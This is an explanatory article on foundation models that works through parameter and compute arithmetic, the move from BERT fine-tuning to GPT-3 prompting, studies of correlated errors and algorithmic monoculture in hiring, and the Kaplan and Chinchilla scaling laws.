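# Foundation models: how scale sets large pretrained networks apart, and what it means for access, auditing and law

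## Parameters, training and compute: what small and large networks share

Foundation models are the large neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other AI products in use today. A company or research group trains the network once on an enormous amount of text, images or other data, and many other people then use it for tasks its makers never trained it for. The name dates from 2021, but the underlying technique is decades older, and beginners still learn it by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. That small network shares most of its working parts with GPT-3, the language model that Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). This section starts with the small network because it is easier to explain.

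### A function with adjustable numbers

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the values that the network multiplies by and adds. These values are called the network's parameters, or weights.

In the beginners' tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning library, the reader builds a digit classifier with layers of 784, 128 and 10 units. Each digit is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. These feed 128 units, or "neurons". Google's *TensorFlow, Keras and deep learning, without a PhD* describes how a unit takes a weighted sum of all its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the result through a simple non-linear function, which in the digit classifier turns negative numbers into zero. The 128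 results feed ten final units, one for each digit, and a last formula turns their outputs into ten probabilities that add up to one.

The middle layer has 784 × 128 = 100,352 weights and 128 biases. The last layer has 128 × 10 = 1,280 weights and 10 biases. The network therefore has 101,770 parameters in total.

During training, the 128 units learn which patterns to respond to without anyone specifying them. In larger image networks with more layers, the early layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and the deeper ones learn to combine these into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI.

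### Training as small changes that reduce a loss

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. That measure is the loss. For one image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gave to the correct digit:

loss = −ln p

The loss is zero if the network gives the right digit a probability of 1. It rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 4.6 at 0.01. An untrained network has random parameters and gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so its loss starts near 2.3.

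Training then repeats a short cycle. The network processes a small batch of images (the forward pass), and the software computes the average loss. A second sweep, from the output back towards the input (the backward pass), produces a slope for every parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that one parameter rose slightly. The software then moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

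new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Practical training methods refine this rule. The tutorial uses a popular one, Adam, which follows the same principle but adapts the step to each parameter.

With 32 images in a batch, one pass through the 60,000 training images takes 1,875 of these steps. In the tutorial's printed output, the loss averages 0.478 over the first pass and 0.076 over the fifth. The five passes take about 13 seconds on a single graphics processor. The finished network classifies 97.5% of new images correctly, though nobody wrote a rule for telling a 3 from an 8.

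GPT-3 learned a different task through the same cycle. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, often a word or part of one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about seven tokens for every five words. Given up to 2,048 tokens of text, GPT-3 outputs a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary being the next one. The loss is again −ln p, where p is now the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

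Researchers often undo the logarithm and report the perplexity, which is 50,257 for that untrained model. On the Penn Tree Bank, an old standard test text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among twenty equally likely words.

The two tasks differ in where the right answers come from. Somebody had to label every digit image, whereas text needs no labelling because the next token is already on the page, so the training set can grow for as long as there is more text to collect. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-supervised learning, and notes that the cost of labels had in practice limited earlier attempts to train a network on one task and reuse it for others.

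### Counting the parameters of GPT-3

GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The lists pass through a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from other tokens according to their relevance, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's list separately, much as the digit classifier processes an image.

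Both parts consist almost entirely of rectangular tables of weights. Write d for the width. Attention needs four tables of d × d weights: three prepare the comparison between tokens and one merges the result. That makes 4d². The feed-forward part stretches each list to four times its length and then shrinks it back, which takes two tables of d × 4d weights, or 8d². A layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues use this approximation for the whole model:

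parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters. Each layer holds 1.8 billion, nearly 18,000 times as many as the entire digit classifier.

The approximation leaves out some parameters, mainly those in the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers at the start. In GPT-3, this table and a smaller one for word positions add only about 0.6 billion parameters, bringing the total to 174.6 billion, the figure that Brown and colleagues use in their compute calculation and round to 175 billion elsewhere. The omission matters much more for small transformers. The smallest of the eight GPT-3 models has 125 million parameters, but the formula gives only 85 million.

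A network's total parameter count is worth quoting because, for a given total, the network's shape (its depth and width) makes little difference to its loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network of 6 layers and width 4,288 with one of 48 layers and width 1,600. Their totals are close, and the 6-layer network's loss came within 3% of the 48-layer network's.

### Training compute

The parameter count describes the finished object. The work that went into making it is the training compute: the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, spent on training. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

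training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses two, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses about twice as many, or four, because it computes slopes for both the parameters and the intermediate results. The rule ignores the computation needed to compare tokens with one another in attention. Brown and colleagues left this out too, because it typically came to less than 10% of the total for the models they examined.

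GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A machine performing a thousand trillion operations every second would need ten years for that. The same rule is only a rough guide for the digit classifier, because Kaplan and colleagues worked it out for transformers and applying it here means counting each image as a token. If the classifier processes its 60,000 images ten times, twice as often as in the tutorial, the rule gives 6 × 101,770 × 600,000, or about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which the same machine would finish in under half a millisecond.

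Training GPT-3 took about a trillion times as much compute as training the classifier. GPT-3 has 1.7 million times as many parameters and processed half a million times as many training examples. Nearly all of the extra compute went into larger steps, because the number of steps grew only about fivefold. The classifier takes 18,750 steps to make ten passes through its data, and GPT-3 took roughly 94,000 steps to process 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million.

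GPT-3's training also involved less repetition. The classifier trains on every image many times, while GPT-3 trained on less than half of its largest source, a filtered web crawl, and went through Wikipedia about three times.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the same rule of six for large "dense" transformers, which use every parameter for every token. The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. This second method works even where there are no tokens to count. In one worked example, an image generator with a billion parameters took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP,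 a third of GPT-3's total. Developers may use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

### What size means physically

Parameters take up memory. At two bytes each, a common format, the digit classifier's parameters fill about 0.2 megabytes, less than a typical phone photograph, and GPT-3's fill about 350 gigabytes. NVIDIA's most powerful consumer graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take eleven of them just to hold GPT-3's weights. In 2020 Brown and colleagues had to divide the network among many chips, splitting both the stack of layers and the individual tables of weights within them. A single specialised chip can now hold all the weights. AMD lists 432 gigabytes of memory for the MI455X, a data-centre processor.

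Large networks are also harder to retrain after a mistake. A student who finds a mistake in the digit classifier can fix it and rerun the training in a few minutes. Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tried to remove passages from the training text that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, but a bug in the filter left some of them in. They could not afford to train the model again, so they analysed how far the overlaps might have distorted the results.

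### From training run to product

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for today's general-purpose models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then prepares the model for use, for instance as an assistant that answers questions, by training it further on examples or through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, and the parameters change to make the rewarded outputs more likely.

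After training, the developer has a large file of numbers and the code to run it. If the developer lets others download the parameters, the model is open-weight, whether or not the training data and code are public. If outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own product or programming interface (API), it is closed. An API lets other people's software send in text and get the output back while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

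Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many different tasks. They noted that the underlying technology was "not new", and the digit classifier illustrates this. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their language models with Adam, the same optimizer that the beginners' tutorial uses for digits. The basic training method therefore doesn't explain what makes a foundation model a different kind of object from the digit classifier.

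## 2018 to 2021: one pretrained network replaces many, and the category gets a name

The digit classifier can do only one job, and making it read letters means collecting labelled letters and training again. Until about 2018, most language software worked in much the same way. To sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, a team labelled a set of reviews and trained a model on them. To answer questions about news articles, a team had to start again with new labels and often a different network design.

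Some parts were already reusable. Brown and colleagues describe how researchers trained word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words, on unlabelled text and fed them into networks built for each task. Later versions represented a word in the context of its sentence, but each task still needed its own network. Research on images had gone further. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *BERT* that an effective recipe there was to take a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and train it a little more on the task at hand.

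### BERT: pretrain once, then fine-tune

BERT, a transformer that Devlin and colleagues built at Google, learns to fill gaps in text instead of predicting the next token. The training software picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. The software replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. This mixture reduces the mismatch between training and the tasks people later use BERT for, where the marker never appears. The network also trains on pairs of sentences, learning to predict whether the second followed the first in the original text. The training text, about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, needed no labels. The larger of the two main versions has 340 million parameters.

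The second step is fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on examples of one task. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT turns the pair of sentences into a list of 1,024 numbers for each token, and the list for a special token at the start serves as a summary of the whole input. The developer adds one layer that turns this list into three scores. This layer adds 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights to the existing 340 million parameters. Training on labelled pairs then adjusts all the parameters, old and new.

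Devlin and colleagues could reproduce every result in their paper from the same pretrained model in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The larger BERT averaged 82.1 across eight language tasks in GLUE, a standard test suite. The best systems from before 2018's pretrained transformers averaged 74.0, and OpenAI's first GPT, which also used pretraining and fine-tuning, averaged 75.1. Some of the largest gains came on tasks with few labelled examples. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, which had only 8,500 training examples, the larger BERT scored 60.5, up from 35.0 for the best earlier system.

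BERT still needed labelled data for every task, and fine-tuning produced a separate copy of the network for each task. Fine-tuning the larger version on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so Devlin and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3: adapting a model by prompt alone

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token of web text. Its designers tried to do without fine-tuning. They relied on being able to write most language tasks as text for the model to continue, such as a passage followed by a question, or an English sentence followed by a request for its French translation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, credits GPT-2 with showing that larger models trained on internet text seemed to improve at many such tasks at once.

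GPT-2 was still poor at most of these tasks. It answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and scored more than 35 points below the best systems on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. It could do some translation between French and English, even though OpenAI had filtered other languages out of the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

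GPT-3 followed in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Brown and colleagues used it to study in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. They compared three conditions:

- zero-shot: the prompt contains an instruction or question but no worked examples;
- one-shot: it also contains one example with its answer;
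- few-shot: it contains as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100.

The examples are part of the input. The model processes them in the same forward pass as the new question, computes no gradients and keeps nothing afterwards. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model really learns a new task this way or recognises one from its training.

The comparison covered eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions such as which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. The models could not look anything up.

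| Parameters | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 350 million | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| 760 million | 14 | 21 | 27 |
| 1.3 billion | 20 | 27 | 32 |
| 2.7 billion | 31 | 36 | 42 |
| 6.7 billion | 39 | 44 | 52 |
| 13 billion | 42 | 51 | 58 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 68 | 71 |

Size mattered more than examples on TriviaQA, where the largest model did better with no examples than the 13-billion-parameter model did with 64. Brown and colleagues observed that the benefit of examples often grows with size, but on this test it grew only up to a point. Giving the models 64 examples added 3 percentage points for the smallest, 16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 7 for the largest.

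LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, shows the pattern more clearly. Fifteen examples in a fill-in-the-blank format cut the smallest model's accuracy from 43% to 22% but raised the largest model's from 76% to 86%. Every model did worse with a single example than with none.

With 64 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned system on TriviaQA, which scored 68% and could search 21 million documents. On Natural Questions it reached 30%, against 37% for a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. Prompting could not yet fully replace fine-tuning, but it took far less work for the person with the task. Instead of ten labelled datasets and ten copies of BERT, ten tasks now needed ten prompts and one set of GPT-3 weights, which could stay on OpenAI's computers.

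### The Stanford definition

The 2021 report that introduced the name "foundation model" had more than a hundred authors, most of them at Stanford University. Bommasani and colleagues defined the term in four parts, each looser than it first appears.

The model must be trained on "broad data". The digit classifier does not qualify because it was trained only on digits. The definition does not specify how broad the data must be, but BERT qualified with books and Wikipedia.

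Training is "generally using self-supervision at scale", that is, on data that need no labels. The word "generally" makes this typical rather than compulsory.

The report gives no figure for scale, whether in parameters, tokens or FLOP. Two of its own examples, BERT and GPT-3, differ about 500-fold in parameters, so a threshold that admitted both would have to be very low. *What are Foundation Models?*, a later explainer from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, includes "large-scale" in its short definition but doesn't give a figure either. Lawmakers who regulate models by size have had to choose their own thresholds.

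Finally, people must be able to adapt the model to "a wide range of downstream tasks". Fine-tuning is given only as an example, so prompting can count too. This requirement concerns what people can use the model for, not how it works internally.

A language model with a billion parameters, trained on general web text, is a borderline case. It is small by current standards, but it is three times the size of BERT and people can adapt it to the same sorts of task, so it is a foundation model, if a weak one.

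Consider a hypothetical weather model with 100 billion parameters, trained on decades of atmospheric measurements to predict the next day's. Its training would be self-supervised, because the record already contains the next day's measurements. It would not be a foundation model if it could only forecast the weather, but its status would be much less clear if other people could easily adapt it to predict floods, crop yields and wind farm output, even with the same size and training data.

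*Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang's reply to early reactions, explicitly includes models of proteins and other molecules in the category, although a protein model learns from only one kind of molecule and so looks just as narrow. "Broad" must then mean broad within a field. Most of the hard cases depend on the range of possible uses, and none depend on parameter count.

The report also identified two characteristics of foundation models, emergence and homogenization. IEEE's summary, *Foundation models*, describes emergence as capabilities appearing as a consequence of scale, with in-context learning as the example. Researchers still dispute how suddenly such abilities appear. Homogenization means that many applications depend on the same few models, because one model works for so many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues saw an advantage in this, since improving the base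 model can benefit everything built on it, but they warned that all the adapted models also inherit its defects.

### Objections to the name and the idea

Some critics complained that "foundation" makes poorly understood systems sound better than they are. Bommasani and Liang replied that the word describes a function, since a foundation is unfinished and useless until someone builds on it. They added that a foundation can be bad, and called the existing models "shaky" in significant ways. They had avoided "foundational" because it suggests basic principles, and they denied that these models were the foundation of AI as a whole. Their centre had considered many other names, including "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model", and held a tournament to choose among them.

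The reply explains the intended meaning, but people may still take "foundation" to mean something that has been inspected and is safe to build on. The 2021 report itself admitted that researchers lacked a clear understanding of how the models work and when they fail, and companies were already building on them.

Another objection was that the idea is only transfer learning renamed. Transfer learning means reusing what a network learned on one task for another, as image researchers had long done with ImageNet. Bommasani and Liang conceded that the models rest on standard ideas in transfer learning, but argued that the existing terms described the wrong thing. "Large language model" left out images and proteins, "self-supervised model" named a training method, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. This is a fair defence of a new word for a new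 role, but BERT's results support the critics' view that the technique was not new, since they came from a familiar method applied to unlabelled text.

Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher, stressed the importance of perceiving and acting in a physical world, which a model trained only on text does not do. Bommasani and Liang agreed that this was important but answered that foundation models need not be limited to text. They pointed to CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text from the internet, and MERLOT, which was trained on YouTube videos with transcribed speech.

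Researchers were objecting to the size of these models before the name "foundation models" appeared. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that ever larger language models harm the environment and are expensive, and that their training sets had grown too large for anyone to document properly. They wanted developers to put more effort into choosing and describing data. Bommasani and Liang largely accepted this kind of criticism. They wrote that the resources needed for training kept most researchers from shaping the models, and called for an end to "indiscriminate scraping". They also acknowledged that a new name might draw attention away from earlier criticism of language models, but thought it should draw attention to that criticism, because a fault matters more in a foundation than elsewhere.

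### Do systems with a common base fail together?

Researchers can test the warning about inherited defects. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had already studied the extreme case, in which many employers or lenders use the same algorithm. They showed that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. They also noted a common worry that applicants could be rejected everywhere because of a characteristic that one algorithm scores poorly.

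Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned that worry into a number:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, all three will reject one applicant in eight. The measure is the actual share divided by this expected share, so if all three actually reject one in four, it is 2. A value of 1 means no more shared failure than chance would produce.

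They then tested whether sharing components makes outcomes more homogeneous. On three algorithmic fairness datasets, training the systems on the same data reliably did. To their surprise, sharing a foundation model did not always do so. With both CLIP and RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, training only a new final layer on top of a frozen model consistently gave more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning the whole network. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning lets each copy's weights move away from their common starting point. If so, prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, should keep systems at least as similar as training only a final layer does.

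Later studies compared language models that are separate products, often from different companies. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from one leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time, while random picks among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

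Common origins explain only a little of this agreement. On the second leaderboard, after controlling for other characteristics, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more if they shared a developer and about 8 more if they shared a base architecture. Most of the agreement above chance therefore also appears between models with no declared connection. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because exam writers design some wrong answers to be tempting, and people choose the same ones.

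*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts instead. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly proportional. Human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Unexpected events also lead any sensible forecaster to err in the same direction, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Leaked answers did not cause the correlation, which was 0.78 after questions that the models might have seen in training were removed.

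Shared errors limit the benefit of consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models lower the accuracy of any equally weighted vote, and they lower it more when their mistakes coincide.

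Groups of models can have the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model fails at once, which is the worst case. Suppose three models each answer four questions and get two wrong. In one arrangement, all three fail question 1, and each fails a different one of the other questions alone. In another, all three get question 1 right, and a different pair fails each of the other questions. Any two models share exactly one error in both arrangements, so the correlation between them is zero in both. Yet all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first arrangement and on none in the second.

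In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this worst case with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 mathematics problems with open-ended answers, all 67 were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. No scheme that picks one of the 67 answers could have scored above 94.8%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate plausibly ranges from about 3% to 8%. Some of the problems may be hard enough to defeat unrelated models too. But tempting multiple-choice options can't explain the shared failures, because the answers were open-ended.

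Shared errors matter most when one model checks another, because agreement then looks like confirmation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

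If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. That overlap would be 8.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% if the correlation were 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families, in 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They counted the errors of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity, rather than errors in the model's written answers. Choosing a checker from another family lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both probes accepted a false claim, which was 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% within a family. With another type of probe, switching families raised the figure slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual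 pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the accuracy of the two models matters at least as much as whether they are related.

### The same people

Evidence about people is much rarer than evidence from test questions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a classifier trained for each client used the results to recommend them or not. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected for all four, but 10% were. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten, also more than chance would produce.

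For comparison, the team reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was what one would expect if the companies had decided independently. The contrast suggests that a common vendor was responsible, but the two datasets differ in the jobs, the countries and what counted as success, and the team had to treat similar made-up applications as coming from the same person.

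The classifiers were not foundation models. They mainly shared the vendor's method and the applicants' game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. The study therefore shows that shared components can concentrate rejections in real hiring, but it doesn't show how much a shared language model would. When the team ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's classifiers, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 classifiers. Applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

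Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate firms screening applicants with language models. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a set of 20, around 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have suited the job badly, and the simulation did not separate them out.

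*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that being shut out of interviews is different from being out of work. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm, though they will probably be different people. A firm whose favourite candidate has gone elsewhere moves down its list, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. When Kim and colleagues limited each person to one job, a single shared model even helped the applicants who found work, because those with several offers could choose the firm they liked best. But sending 30 applications instead of one made a match only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely when they ranked at random.

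This defence works only where the number of places is fixed. If fifteen models give the same wrong answer about Colombian law, nobody else gets a better answer as a result.

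## 2020 to 2026: why parameter count stopped being the measure of size

OpenAI had good reason to expect GPT-3's size to improve its performance. Earlier in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had trained many smaller language models and found that the loss fell in a regular way as the models grew. Other developers then built increasingly large networks, and for about two years the parameter count was a fair guide to how much work had gone into a model. It is now a poor guide, partly because the advice that OpenAI's researchers drew from their results turned out to be wrong.

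### The case for bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues described their results with power laws, formulas in which one quantity depends on another raised to a fixed power. A formula of this kind that predicts loss from parameters, data or training compute is called a scaling law. For a model with N parameters, plenty of data and enough training, they found

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 16%, whether the model grows from 1 million parameters to 10 million or from 100 million to 1 billion. The loss followed similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

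"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) fitted its laws to models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting token and position embeddings, and to training sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more than a hundred times larger than the largest of these models.

By the rule of six, a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the size of the model must halve the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows with compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens with compute to the power 0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By their estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

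"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended stopping training while a model's loss was still about 10% above its eventual level. A model trained this way must be 2.7 times larger than one trained to within 2% of its own final loss, but it reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

Developers built larger models but trained them on almost the same amount of data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

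### Chinchilla: a smaller model with more data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a very different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens.

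One method was to train models of fixed sizes in runs of different lengths and record which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. For each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too little text.

The remaining method fitted a formula to the final losses, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

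L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

For Gopher, the formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. Most of the avoidable loss came from too little data, and making the model larger could have reduced the loss by at most 0.05.

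At the best split of a fixed compute budget, if a developer increases N by 1% and reduces D by 1%, the benefit of the extra parameters cancels the harm from having fewer tokens. The best N is therefore proportional to compute raised to the power b/(a + b), which is about 0.46 with the unrounded exponents. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, and both should roughly double when compute quadruples.

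Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21 trillion for one with 1 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

They tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher.

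Chinchilla also used a newer version of the Adam optimizer and split text into tokens slightly differently, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The team's smaller experiments showed that the optimizer change helped. There were also only two models of this size to compare. Still, Chinchilla scored higher on nearly every test with a quarter of the parameters, and it was cheaper to run.

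### Checking the formula

The three methods did not agree as well as they first seemed to. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

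L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

This version implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

Two mistakes had distorted the original formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set. Their fitting software had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stopping also explained the original margins of error, which were so narrow that achieving them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The re-analysis corrected the formula but still supported the original advice.

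Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' different conclusion to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the older analysis on two datasets and found that changing the schedule was not essential to closing the gap. They traced the gap instead to how the last layer's computation was counted, how long the warm-up at the start of training lasted, and optimizer settings that had to be adjusted for each model size. With these corrected, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

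The number 20 is still a rule of thumb. Bi and colleagues (2024), cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that better data lowers the best ratio. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work. The Chinchilla formula may also be improvable. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that gave smaller errors in most of the paper's tests. On one set of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

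### One budget, two very different models

Suppose a developer has 10²⁴ FLOP to spend, about three times GPT-3's training compute.

With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², floating-point operations. A budget of 10²⁴ operations therefore gives a model of about 91 billion parameters, trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens.

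The older rule takes one more step. Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the budget is 11,574 petaflop-days. Their formula uses the compute needed with very small batches, which is half the compute needed at the batch size they recommend. The figure to put into it is therefore 5,787:

parameters = 1.3 billion × 5,787^0.73 ≈ 725 billion

The rule of six then leaves enough compute for about 230 billion tokens.

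| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend mostly on size (2020) | 725 billion | 230 billion | 0.3 |
| 20 tokens per parameter (2022) | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 |
| Corrected formula (2024) | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 |

For the same budget, the two rules recommend models that differ eightfold in size. According to the corrected formula, the 725-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 2.00 and the 91-billion-parameter model a loss of 1.96. This small difference matters because a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter could reach 2.00 with about a quarter of the budget.

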